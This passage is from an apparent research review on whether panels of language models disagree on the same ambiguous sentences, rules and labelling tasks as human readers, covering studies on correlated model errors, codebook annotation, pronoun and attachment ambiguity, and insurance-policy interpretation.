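He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measure disagreement about rules more directly in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They imagine a set of "reasonable interpreters", whose interpretations must rely on the rule's text, have some legal or practical support and be free of contradictions. Each interpreter decides whether a response complies with a rule, and the entropy of their verdicts measures the disagreement.

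In one experiment, five open models applied 56 rules, adapted from the principles Anthropic published for Claude in 2023, to 1,000 real conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of them, this happened in more than 85%. One of the two requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". Models would understandably differ over whether, for example, a correct answer to a spelling question does that. They may disagree more about whether the rule applies at all than about what its words mean.

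The measure is strict, since one dissenter among five is enough for a rule to count among the 20. With two possible verdicts, a 4–1 split has an entropy of 0.72 bits and a 3–2 split has 0.97 bits, but both count equally.

In a second experiment, He and colleagues used a single model as all the interpreters, giving it 12 different prompts based on legal principles of interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly or according to its purpose. Another model then rewrote five of the most divisive rules. A rule that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery became a rule that it must not "promote or condone" them, and average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. A literal reader could say that a pasta recipe violates the original rule because it doesn't oppose torture or slavery, but the recipe clearly satisfies the new one. However, the new rule is also weaker, because a response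 that describes torture neutrally may now comply.

He and colleagues also claim, incorrectly, that restricting the set of interpretive strategies can't increase entropy. If nine of 12 interpreters classify a response as compliant, the entropy is 0.81 bits. If a restriction leaves six interpreters, split three to three, the entropy rises to 1 bit. In their experiments, telling all the models to use the same strategy usually reduced disagreement, but how well it worked depended on the rule.

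### Ambiguity relative to a model's knowledge

A model can't choose a reading it hasn't learned. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has two correct answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. They call the full set of correct answers the question's *world ambiguity*, and the subset that a particular model has learned and can give its *model ambiguity*. If a model has learned only about the 2016 film, its model ambiguity contains only Johansson, while the world ambiguity still contains both actors.

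They estimate the second set by asking a model for all plausible answers, having it write a more specific question for each answer, and asking it each of those questions several times. An answer counts if the model gives it reliably. In their tests, larger models could give more of the correct answers, but even the strongest fell well short of giving them all.

Tang and colleagues argue that a model should ask the user what they mean only if it knows at least two answers, since otherwise it has no alternatives to offer. This makes sense as a rule for what a given model can usefully do, but it doesn't make the user safer. If a model knows only the 2016 film, someone who meant the 1967 film still gets the wrong name, and a panel of such models would be unanimous. The water tank example has the same problem, but the cause there is a shared assumption rather than missing knowledge.

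The definition also depends on whether the model can answer the question under each reading. A model that has information about both films but lacks one of the cast lists could still ask which film the user means, but under this definition the question isn't ambiguous for that model. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also ignore how likely each reading is. A question with two valid answers can be innocuous because nearly everyone who asks it means the same film.

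### What the flags were checked against

The table shows what each method varies and how its researchers checked the results.

| Method | What varies | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Hall and Eiers | Five runs of one model | No check of the flags against human readers |
| Jia and colleagues | 20 runs of one model | Hidden software tests, no human readers |
| Dai and colleagues | Notation and repeated runs | Correct and faulty program outputs, no human readers |
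| *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework* | Background articles | Labels from two domain experts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Twelve models, and three model judges | The researchers' own reading of examples |
| He and colleagues | Five models, or 12 prompts for one model | Seven people judged whether rewriting had changed the rules' meaning, but nobody checked the flags |
| Tang and colleagues | Answers that one model can give | Answers listed in existing datasets, no survey of readers |

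The experts' labels for the retrieval framework come closest to a check against human readers. The two experts worked separately and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89 (Cohen's version, for two raters). They marked 76 of 288 requirements as ambiguous. But they were judging whether other people might misread a requirement, and they didn't record their own readings for comparison. While labelling, they also saw novice, intermediate and expert interpretations from GPT-4, which may have steered both towards the same labels.

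None of these researchers asked a group of people to interpret the same texts individually and compared their disagreements with the models'. The flagged sentences could therefore include many that people understand in the same way, and the models could agree unanimously on sentences that divide people.

### Shared training and false unanimity

Missed ambiguities are a particular worry because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

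*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison may exaggerate the gap. Surprising events also lead all forecasters to make errors, which raises the correlation even if they reason independently.

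Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both do so is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

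Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of them. With a correlation of 0.36, the average Gorbett and colleagues found for models from the same family, the figure is 9.8%. With 0.26, the average for models from different families, it is 8.2%. The difference they measured was even smaller, 9.8% against 8.9%, and with another way of reading the models' judgments it went slightly the other way. (They took these judgments from the models' internal activations rather than their written answers, but errors in the written answers were also correlated.)

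A larger panel doesn't solve the problem either. Gorbett and colleagues cite Kohli's finding that nine leading models acting as judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes. By a standard formula, *n* votes with an average correlation *r* are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent votes. Nine votes are equivalent to two if *r* is about 0.44, and at that correlation a thousand would be equivalent to only 2.3.

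The same arithmetic shows how a panel can be unanimous about a sentence that divides people. Suppose that 30% of people choose the less common reading and that each of five models also has a 30% chance of choosing it. If the models choose independently, all five will agree only about 17% of the time. If shared training makes all five choose the same reading for half of such sentences, and they choose independently for the other half, they will agree about 59% of the time, even though each model individually still matches the human split.

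*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so using better models may make the readers less independent. It also found that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, so a researcher who picked both for variety would in effect have only one reader.

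All of this evidence comes from tasks with a right answer, so it applies only indirectly to ambiguous sentences, which can have two reasonable readings. It still suggests that researchers should keep the minority answers. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, even though the majority was often wrong. When one model disagrees with the rest of a panel, its answer may be a mistake, but it may also be the reading that the customer intended.

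## Do models and people split on the same texts when labelling them?

Social scientists often sort thousands of texts into categories, for example by whether a speech is about taxes. They write the rules in a *codebook*, which people or models then apply. Since several people often label the same text, researchers can compare disagreement among people with disagreement among models, which the studies of model panels didn't do. This evidence bears only indirectly on requirements, because two people can understand a sentence in the same way and still disagree about whether to label it emotional.

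### Comparing disagreement text by text

To compare people with models, a researcher has several of each label every text independently, then measures each group's disagreement on each text by the Gini impurity or entropy of its labels. The correlation between the two sets of scores is close to 1 if the texts that divide people most also divide models most, and close to 0 if there is no relationship. Pearson's correlation compares the scores themselves, while Spearman's compares only their rankings.

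Overall agreement between models and people doesn't show whether they split on the same texts. If a model matches the majority of people on 90 of 100 texts, its ten mismatches could be on the most divisive texts or on ones that everybody finds obvious. A high correlation between the two groups' levels of disagreement doesn't show that they prefer the same label, either. If 80% of people but only 20% of models apply a label to a text, both groups have the same level of disagreement (a Gini impurity of 0.32).

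### How small human panels limit the correlation

Most datasets have only a few human labels per text, so the human scores depend heavily on who happened to do the labelling. With two possible labels, a panel of three is either unanimous or split two to one. If a share *p* of the population would choose the less common label, the panel splits with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*).

Suppose *p* is 10% for half of the texts and 30% for the other half. Panels of three would split on 27% of the first half and 63% of the second. A model that always identified the correct half for each text would have a correlation of only about 0.36 with the panels' splits. With 100 judges per text, the same model would reach about 0.94.

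In general, the highest correlation with human scores that a perfect model can be expected to reach is the square root of the scores' reliability, as *SCRIBE* (2026) explains for average ratings. Reliability is the share of the variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the texts. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), which used people's ratings of street images, the limit was 0.366 with one rating per image, 0.780 with ten and 0.870 with twenty. Those figures are for average ratings, and measuring disagreement usually takes more judges. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which studied how far annotators divide into opposing camps, found that adding annotators beyond about 20 per text brought little improvement.

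Small panels also underestimate entropy, especially when there are many labels. Three people who each choose one label can produce at most 1.585 bits, even if the wider population is evenly divided among five labels and so has an entropy of 2.32 bits. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, estimates the average shortfall as roughly (*K* − 1)/(2*n* ln 2) bits for *n* annotators and *K* plausible labels. For three annotators and five labels, that is nearly one bit.

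### Fourteen political science tasks

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 published political science studies. The tasks included identifying negative campaigning, moral rhetoric and arguments about gun control. For each task, they drew 100 texts at random and labelled them separately, without discussing difficult cases. Thirteen models, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled the same texts with the same codebooks.

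Agreement among the three coders varied widely across tasks. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.87 for negative campaigning but −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. The paper therefore reports results separately for the seven tasks with an alpha above 0.4 and the seven below it.

| | More reliable tasks | Less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Texts on which the coders were unanimous | 565 | 440 |
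| Texts on which they split | 135 | 260 |
| Models' mean Gini impurity, coders unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Models' mean Gini impurity, coders split | 0.250 | 0.239 |
| Models' agreement with a held-out coder, other two agree | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Models' agreement with a held-out coder, other two disagree | 0.66 | 0.65 |

With 13 models, the Gini impurity is 0.142 if one model dissents and 0.260 if two do. The average was therefore close to the value for two dissenting models on texts the coders disagreed on, and little more than half the value for one on the other texts.

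If these averages give every text equal weight, the correlation between the models' Gini impurity and whether the coders split must be at least about 0.33 in both groups of tasks. It would be that low only if the models were either unanimous or evenly divided on every text, which would spread the scores as widely as possible. Even this minimum is substantial for a panel of only three coders.

### What agreement with a held-out coder means

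The last two rows of the table come from a different test. Nakamura and colleagues set one coder aside and called a text "clear" if the other two agreed and "ambiguous" if they didn't. They then checked how often each model matched the held-out coder. They did this for each of the three coders in turn.

On clear texts in the more reliable tasks, the models matched the held-out coder 89% of the time. Based on the counts in the table, the other two coders matched that coder about 93% of the time, so the models predicted the held-out label nearly as well as a person did.

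On ambiguous texts, the models matched the held-out coder about 66% of the time. The other two coders disagree about a yes-or-no label on these texts, so the held-out coder must side with one of them and form a two-to-one majority. The models therefore chose the majority's label about 66% of the time and the lone dissenter's about 34%, whereas guessing would give 50% each. A fourth person would also match the majority about 66% of the time if the wider population divided 78 to 22 on each of these texts (0.78² + 0.22² ≈ 0.66).

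The Gini comparison is better evidence than the fall from 89% to 66% that the same texts divide both people and models. The fall could occur even if all 13 models gave the same answer, because when people are divided about a text, the held-out coder's label is harder to predict and the models would match it less often.

### Crowd workers, experts and a clearer codebook

Nakamura and colleagues coded the texts themselves, and three people is a small panel. To check their results, they recruited 165 crowd workers in the United States and gave each one 20 texts from a single task, half of them the texts the models had agreed on most and half the texts they had agreed on least. The crowd workers' Gini impurity was 0.14 higher on the texts the models had agreed on least, and 0.10 higher on texts that had split the three coders than on those that had not. The 0.14 difference is larger than it would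 be for randomly chosen texts, because the texts came from the two extremes of model agreement.

Both groups might also have disagreed because some texts had a correct label but were difficult. Untrained coders and weak models could both mislabel a text that an expert would find easy. As a partial check, five specialists labelled the same 20 texts from either the climate security task or the fiscal policy task. They agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts the models had agreed about, but only 60% of the time on texts the models had disagreed about. On those two tasks, however, the crowd workers agreed slightly more often on the texts the models disagreed about (66%) than on the others (60%).

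The result doesn't depend entirely on the codebooks that Nakamura and colleagues wrote. They repeated the analysis on three more studies with existing codebooks, two of which had separate labels from several original coders. In one of these two, on nostalgic rhetoric, the models' mean Gini impurity rose from 0.163 where the four original coders agreed to 0.304 where they didn't. In the other, it rose from 0.276 to 0.364, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

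Some of the disagreement came from unclear rules. One task was to decide whether passages from foreign-policy records concerned an adversary's domestic politics. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote its codebook with clearer definitions, explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and advice about mixed cases. When the coders labelled the same texts again, their alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more closely with the coders, several reaching between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse.

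This result is promising, but it comes from one task. The coders had seen the texts before and had written the new rules themselves, so experience may explain some of their improvement. The models kept no memory of their first attempt, so their gains are better evidence that the new wording helped.

The examples suggest that people often disagreed about where a category ends rather than about what a sentence means. In the emotive rhetoric task, for instance, the codebook left it unclear whether routine parliamentary thanks and praise should count. Nakamura and colleagues also tested whether six features of the texts, including negation, hedging and pronouns with several possible antecedents, predicted disagreement. Only length clearly predicted it, and only among people. The results therefore don't show requirements engineers that models detect ambiguous pronouns. They are more relevant to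 someone writing rules that other people or AI agents will have to apply.

### Emotions in Reddit comments

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker relationship for emotions. The study used 2,000 Reddit comments, each of which three to five people had labelled with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". It had four models label every comment 40 times at various temperatures, and compared the entropy of each model's labels with that of the human labels.

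Spearman's correlation between model uncertainty and human disagreement was between 0.20 and 0.24 for all four untuned models (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B). It was 0.47 for RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model that other developers had trained on human labels from the same collection. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that the untuned models' uncertainty is far too weakly related to human disagreement to substitute for it.

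The small human panels can't fully explain the low figures, since RoBERTa did much better against the same human labels. But some of the 2,000 comments may have been in RoBERTa's training data, which would inflate its score. The sample had a larger share of comments with complete agreement or complete disagreement than the full collection does. That should make a relationship easier to find, so the untuned models might do even worse on ordinary comments.

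Some of the entropy that the study calls uncertainty may also come from mixed emotion, because annotators and models could choose several emotions for one comment. If everyone chose both "joy" and "love", the labels would have an entropy of one bit even though nobody disagreed. A survey with one answer per person would avoid this.

The models matched people more closely on some emotions than on others. The correlation between the share of people who chose a label and the share of a model's answers that did ranged from 0.63 to 0.76 for "gratitude", but only from 0.06 to 0.18 for "realization". Gratitude often comes with an obvious word such as "thanks", whereas recognising realization usually means inferring the writer's state of mind. Three of the four models also applied "disapproval" much more often than people did, and pooling their answers wouldn't remove this shared bias.

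### Many labels for the same inference

Natural language inference, the task that AmbiEnt used, has some of the best data on human disagreement. The ChaosNLI dataset has 100 human labels for each of its sentence pairs. Choi (2026) analysed 3,113 of these pairs in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* In one pair, the first sentence says that tourist information offices can be very helpful, and the second says that some are very unhelpful. Of the 100 annotators, 49 said that the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it, 26 said that it contradicts the first, and 25 said that it follows. Five annotators could easily have given a misleading picture of that split.

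ChaosNLI includes only pairs on which just three of five earlier annotators had agreed, so it has few of the easy cases found in ordinary text. Correlations tend to be lower when a sample covers a narrow range. Cases that seem easy can also hide disagreement. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) collected new labels for sentence pairs and found disagreement even on some that the original annotators had labelled unanimously.

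Which pairs will divide people is difficult to predict from the wording alone. Choi found that words such as "not", "every" and "most", which change what follows from a sentence, explained only a few percent of the variation in entropy. Some of the rest may come from the instructions. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) attributes part of the disagreement to annotators not being told whether to assume that both sentences refer to the same things, which is much like having an unclear codebook.

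Some disagreement also depends more on the annotators than on the text. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analysed VariErr NLI, a dataset in which four annotators labelled 500 pairs and later reviewed the labels. It found that stable differences between the annotators contributed to the disagreement. If one person consistently accepts looser inferences than another, their disagreement is weak evidence of which sentences are ambiguous. A model panel would reproduce this disagreement only if its members differed in the same way.

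Annotators who choose the same label can still read the text differently. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) asked annotators to explain their choices. In about 13% of the items, they chose the same label for very different reasons.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models directly. Five people labelled each of 225 sentence pairs and rated their own confidence, and 13 models gave a probability for each label. Each model's entropy was compared with human uncertainty, measured by the entropy of the human labels and by low average confidence. The correlations were weak. Their median across both measures was 0.235, and it fell to 0.147 when an image replaced the first sentence.

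People were fairly confident even when they disagreed. On a scale from 1 to 6, their average confidence was 5.39 for sentence pairs they all labelled the same way and 4.67 for pairs on which they split three to two. Asking people or models how sure they are therefore can't replace comparing their answers.

### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

A model that writes out its reasoning might consider more interpretations of a text, or it might settle on one. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this on five datasets covering hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. They compared ordinary models, with and without instructions to reason step by step, against DeepSeek-R1 and related models. DeepSeek trained R1 to reason at length by rewarding correct answers to problems with checkable solutions,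 such as maths problems.

On texts that strongly divided people, the R1 models estimated the size of the split more accurately than ordinary models in only 9 of 50 matched comparisons. Making the R1 models reason for longer rarely helped, but telling ordinary models to reason step by step usually did. Ni and colleagues read the models' reasoning on 40 texts and found that the R1 models' reasoning was mostly based on everyone applying the guidelines in the same way, while the ordinary models' reasoning covered how people's backgrounds might affect their answers.

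However, whether this kind of training harms performance depends on the comparison. When the models saw no worked examples, the R1 models' average error on the divisive texts ranged from 0.22 to 0.26 across the datasets. For ordinary models, it ranged from 0.19 to 0.24 with step-by-step reasoning and from 0.22 to 0.29 without it. The R1 models were more accurate than ordinary models without step-by-step reasoning on four of the five datasets. On randomly chosen texts, they were not clearly better or worse at predicting which ones would divide people.

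Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They recorded the probabilities that each of seven reasoning models gave to the possible answers on ChaosNLI before and after it reasoned. In 19 of 21 comparisons, reasoning brought these probabilities closer to the shares of people who had chosen each answer.

They then gave each model reasoning that other models had written. On one part of the dataset, the choice of reasoning text explained about 99% of the variation in accuracy, but only 9% of the variation in how closely the model's probabilities matched the shares of people who chose each answer. The choice of model explained 83% of the variation in that match. The reasoning largely determined which answer the model ranked first, but had much less influence on how much probability it gave the other answers.

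The two studies are compatible because reasoning can improve a model's estimates on average and still be a poor way to find out how many people would disagree. The way researchers obtain the estimate also matters. In 95% of their comparisons, Ni and colleagues found that asking a model what share of people would choose a label matched human variation better than sampling ten answers. Asking for the share makes the model predict people's answers, whereas each model in a panel of readers only gives its own.

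### Why do the results differ?

Nakamura and colleagues found a stronger relationship even though they had the smallest panel of human judges, so having too few judges can't explain the gap between the studies. However, three judges choosing between two labels may give a steadier measure than three to five judges choosing among 28. The way the studies present their results also makes the gap look larger than it is. A mean Gini impurity that more than triples is more striking than a correlation of 0.33, but the same data could produce both. The minimum of 0.33 is still higher than the 0.20 to 0.24 for untuned models in the emotion study and the median for inference, although the inference figure partly reflects people's confidence rather than their disagreement.

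Using a panel of different models is probably part of the explanation. In the emotion and inference studies, the researchers compared people with one model at a time. Nakamura and colleagues also tested models individually, running each of seven open models ten times on the political science texts. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts that split the coders, compared with 11% of the others. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B also changed their labels significantly more often on the split texts, but the other four models showed no clear difference. Gemma 3 27B changed its label on only 2% of the split texts, so its repeated answers would have missed nearly all the human disagreement.

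Changing the prompt's wording was more informative than repeated runs. Across 64 versions of the instructions, six of the seven models gave more varied labels on texts the coders disagreed on. A researcher with only one model would therefore do better to vary the wording than to run the same prompt repeatedly.

How closely models match human disagreement also depends on the kind of task. Ni and colleagues used the same models and methods on all their datasets, but the average correlation with human variation ranged from 0.10 for ambiguous emotions to 0.36 for hate speech among ordinary models that answered immediately without examples. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that people agreed more about media bias when two of three models put most of their probability on one label, but the pattern was less consistent for hate speech. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models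 were less certain about questions on which three annotators disagreed, and they could answer that a question was hard to decide. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) found that models' uncertainty largely didn't follow human disagreement on two image-labelling benchmarks.

None of these studies varies the task, the type of panel and the number of judges separately, so we can't tell how much each contributes. ChaosNLI would allow a cleaner test. Its 100 human labels per item make the human scores fairly precise, and a researcher could calculate the correlation for each model on its own and then for a panel of different models answering the same questions.

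## Do models and people split on the same ambiguous sentences?

For requirements, a more direct test than labelling is to ask people and models what an ambiguous sentence means, and compare each one's answer. The table shows the five possible outcomes for any one sentence, with invented counts for a sentence with two readings, A and B.

| Outcome | 20 people (A–B) | Ten models (A–B) | Result for a writer who polls only the models |
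|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups split | 11–9 | 6–4 | A correct warning |
| Only people split | 11–9 | 10–0 | No warning of a real misunderstanding |
| Only models split | 20–0 | 6–4 | A false alarm |
| Both agree on one reading | 20–0 | 10–0 | No warning, and none needed |
| Each group agrees on a different reading | 20–0 | 0–10 | No warning, although a model that acts on the sentence will do something no human reader expects |

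In the last two rows, entropy and Gini impurity are zero for both groups, so a researcher can tell these outcomes apart only by comparing the readings themselves.

Averages over many sentences also hide how readers divide on each one. Suppose that people choose reading A 30% of the time across 100 sentences. They might split 30 to 70 on every sentence, or they might all choose A for 30 sentences and all choose B for the other 70. At a threshold of 0.8, every sentence is nocuous in the first case and none is in the second. Most published comparisons of people and models report such averages.

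### Two people and one pronoun

*CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) used AmbiCoref, a set of 1,930 sentences that other researchers had built from templates. Each sentence mentions two people and then uses a pronoun for one of them. In about half, the wording favours one person, as in "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question". The rest are ambiguous, such as "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon".

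People and models chose from the same five options: definitely the first person, probably the first, mostly ambiguous, probably the second, and definitely the second. The human answers came from the original dataset. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B answered each question three times. The table shows how often the answers to a sentence were identical.

| | Clear sentences | Ambiguous sentences | Fall (percentage points) |
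|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21.6% | 9.4% | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 40.4% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 25.7% | 23.6% | 2.1 |

The human figures measure agreement between different people, while the model figures measure agreement between runs of one model, so the levels aren't comparable. The drop in agreement under ambiguity is more informative. Ambiguity more than halved the rate of identical answers among people but lowered it by less than a tenth for either model. In sentences about sending or giving something, both models were slightly more consistent when the pronoun was ambiguous. Rerunning either model would therefore have helped very little in finding ambiguous pronouns.

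This measure counts "definitely Matthew" and "probably Matthew" as different answers, so it picks up differences in confidence as well as conflicting readings. Part of the fall in human agreement may come from people who kept the same reading but felt less sure of it.

People didn't find all of the "clear" sentences clear, either. They chose the intended person 76.8% of the time, counting both degrees of confidence. Since that average is below 80%, at least some of these sentences would be nocuous at a threshold of 0.8.

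### Resolving clear pronouns or detecting ambiguous ones

Shore and colleagues also tried simpler prompts. When they gave the models only the sentence and a question such as "Who wanted to ask a question?", both models usually chose the intended person in clear sentences but rarely pointed out the ambiguity in ambiguous ones. Allowing the answer "ambiguous" often helped the models detect more ambiguity, but they also gave that answer for clear sentences.

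| Reader and prompt | Correct on clear sentences | Ambiguity detected in ambiguous ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, question only | 90.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1, may answer "ambiguous" | 86.2% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1, may answer "ambiguous" after reasoning | 42.9% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o, question only | 87.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o, may answer "ambiguous" | 41.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o, "can the ambiguity here be resolved" | 5.2% | 99.6% |
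| o3, may answer "ambiguous" | 41.6% | 73.2% |
| People, five options | 76.8% | 78.5% |

Shore and colleagues conclude that the models can do either task well but not both at once, whereas people balance the two. The most extreme result is partly due to a leading question, since "can the ambiguity here be resolved" implies there is an ambiguity. But o3, a reasoning model, showed the same pattern with a neutral prompt.

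However, the scoring exaggerates the human advantage. "Probably Matthew" counts as correct if the sentence is clear and as detecting ambiguity if it isn't, so someone who answered "probably" every time could score 100% on both tasks. Models had no such middle option in the prompts that let them answer "ambiguous". If only "definitely" counts as correct, people score 50.9% on the clear sentences, not far above GPT-4o's 41.9%. A fair comparison would probably fall between these two ways of scoring.

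People may also notice ambiguity less often when nobody asks about it. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined dialogues in which a builder follows another person's instructions. It found only one builder's question that seemed to be about an ambiguous reference. Otherwise the builders acted on a guess, while models given the same dialogues sometimes asked for clarification.

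How often the models answered "ambiguous" also depended on the task. GPT-4o detected none of 62 ambiguous pairs from AmbiEnt when given the same prompt with which it had detected 83.4% of the ambiguous pronouns. This is the opposite of the overflagging in many detection benchmarks, and it shows that detection scores depend heavily on how researchers ask the question.

The trade-off matters less for a panel of readers, because its members only have to give a reading, and the models did that well when given the question alone. A panel depends on those answers varying more on ambiguous sentences than on clear ones. The consistency figures don't show whether they do, because they come from the five-option prompt.

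### Who had the beard?

Models can also favour the same reading as people, but more strongly. Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) tested sentences such as "The doctor met the son of the man who had a beard" in *Who Relies More on World Knowledge and Bias for Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution*. Here "who had a beard" could describe "son", the higher noun in the sentence's grammatical structure, or "man", the lower one.

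Lee and colleagues asked 65 native English speakers to choose between the two nouns. The speakers chose the higher noun in 26.8% of ambiguous cases, compared with 15.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 15.7% for Llama 3.1 and 19.7% for GPT-4o. If every sentence divided readers in these proportions, the leading reading's certainty would be about 73% for people and 80% to 85% for the models. With a certainty threshold of 80%, the sentences would then be nocuous for people but innocuous for the models. But these figures are averages, and individual sentences may divide readers differently.

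The study gives some results for individual sentences, but only for those where general knowledge was supposed to settle the meaning. In "the son of the woman who had a beard", for example, the son is more likely to have the beard. When the intended answer was the higher noun (here, "son"), people chose it only 64.1% of the time. Many even took "the baby of the mother who was in a stroller" to mean that the mother was in the stroller. Lee and colleagues see such answers as a sign of human flexibility, but inattention could also explain them.

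All three models chose the unintended reading on 18 of these sentences. Lee and colleagues divided the 65 people into three groups, so each sentence had about 22 human readers.

| People who also chose the unintended reading | Number of sentences |
|---|---|
| 10 to 18 | 11 |
| 1 to 9 | 6 |
| None | 1 |

The sentence in the last row is a real example of the fifth outcome. All three models chose one noun, and everyone in the human panel chose the other. For most of the remaining 17, people were probably divided while the models were unanimous, so a panel of these three models would not have flagged the ambiguity.

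Lee and colleagues suggest that the overlap in the first row makes models useful for finding sentences that people will interpret in different ways, but the evidence is modest. Claude always chose the intended noun when it was the lower one, so the higher noun must have been the intended one in all 18 sentences. On sentences of that type, people chose the unintended noun 36% of the time on average, or about eight readers in 22, so ten or more is only slightly above average.

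In other languages, the models often leaned the opposite way from people. Earlier research found that speakers of Spanish, Russian, Japanese and Korean tend to prefer the higher noun. Claude chose it only about 25% of the time in Spanish and 14% in Korean. Llama was closer to the human preference in Russian and Spanish, choosing the higher noun 58% and 56% of the time. Lee and colleagues surveyed only English speakers, so the human preferences for other languages come from studies that used different sentences. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned an English preference from mostly English training data. If so, a panel of models trained on similar data could unanimously misjudge how Spanish or Korean readers would understand a requirement.

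### One child or several?

*Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (Fang, Li and Cong, 2025) found that models and people preferred opposite readings of English sentences like "A child climbed every tree." This sentence can mean that one child climbed them all or that different children climbed different trees. The researchers paired each sentence with two short stories, one for each reading, and counted a model as preferring the reading whose story made the sentence more probable. They compared the results with ratings that people had given in an earlier study.

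For "Every child climbed a tree", people and most of the models preferred the reading in which each child climbed a different tree. For "A child climbed every tree", people preferred the reading in which a single child climbed all the trees, and this preference was stronger than their preference for the first sentence. None of the seven models clearly shared it in English, and four clearly preferred the reading with several children.

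This is weak evidence about current models, because the seven models tested were versions of BERT, GPT-2 and a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, released between 2018 and 2023. The human ratings also don't show how many people would choose each reading, because people rated the sentence separately after each story and could accept it both times.

### A confident model against most people

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) had a larger human panel for each item. It used 138 short insurance disputes (unrelated to Chantree's 138 coordination examples) from an earlier survey. For each dispute, an average of 30 native English speakers in the United States had judged whether the policy covered the claim, answering "yes", "no" or "can't decide". In one dispute, a policy covers "car accessories (while in or on the car)" and the owner claims for a damaged GPS device.

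Much of this wording is vague rather than ambiguous. People who disagree about whether "accessories" includes the GPS device disagree about how far the category extends, not about which of two separate meanings the word has. In this respect, the study is closer to labelling texts with a codebook than to working out what a pronoun refers to.

Purushothama and colleagues compared the share of people who said the claim was covered with the difference between the probabilities a model gave to "covered" and "not covered". They measured the fit with *R*², the share of the variation in human answers that a straight line based on the model's probabilities accounts for. GPT-4 had the best result of the 15 models, 0.60, with a simple yes-or-no question. The only other model above 0.5 was the instruction-tuned Llama 70B, at 0.52.

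GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority's answer for 83% of the disputes, using a cut-off chosen to fit the human data. Always predicting "covered" would be right for 61%.

An *R*² of 0.60 doesn't mean that GPT-4 was unsure where people were divided. The fitted line has a slope of 0.26 and crosses 50% where GPT-4's probability difference is −0.25. When GPT-4 puts all its probability on "covered", the difference is 1 and the predicted human share is

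0.5 + 0.26 × (1 + 0.25) = 0.825

When it puts all its probability on "not covered", the difference is −1 and the predicted share is

0.5 + 0.26 × (−1 + 0.25) = 0.305

So even when GPT-4 gives a claim no chance of being covered, the line predicts that about 31% of people will say it is covered. Repeated runs of GPT-4 wouldn't reveal this disagreement, because they would all give the same answer.

In one insurance dispute, GPT-4 strongly favored the answer that most people rejected. A sculptor fills an upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in. The tub cracks, and paint leaks through the floor and damages the walls. Her policy covers damage from "a sudden, unforeseen flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4 favored "covered" with a probability difference of 0.85, but only 17% of people chose that answer.

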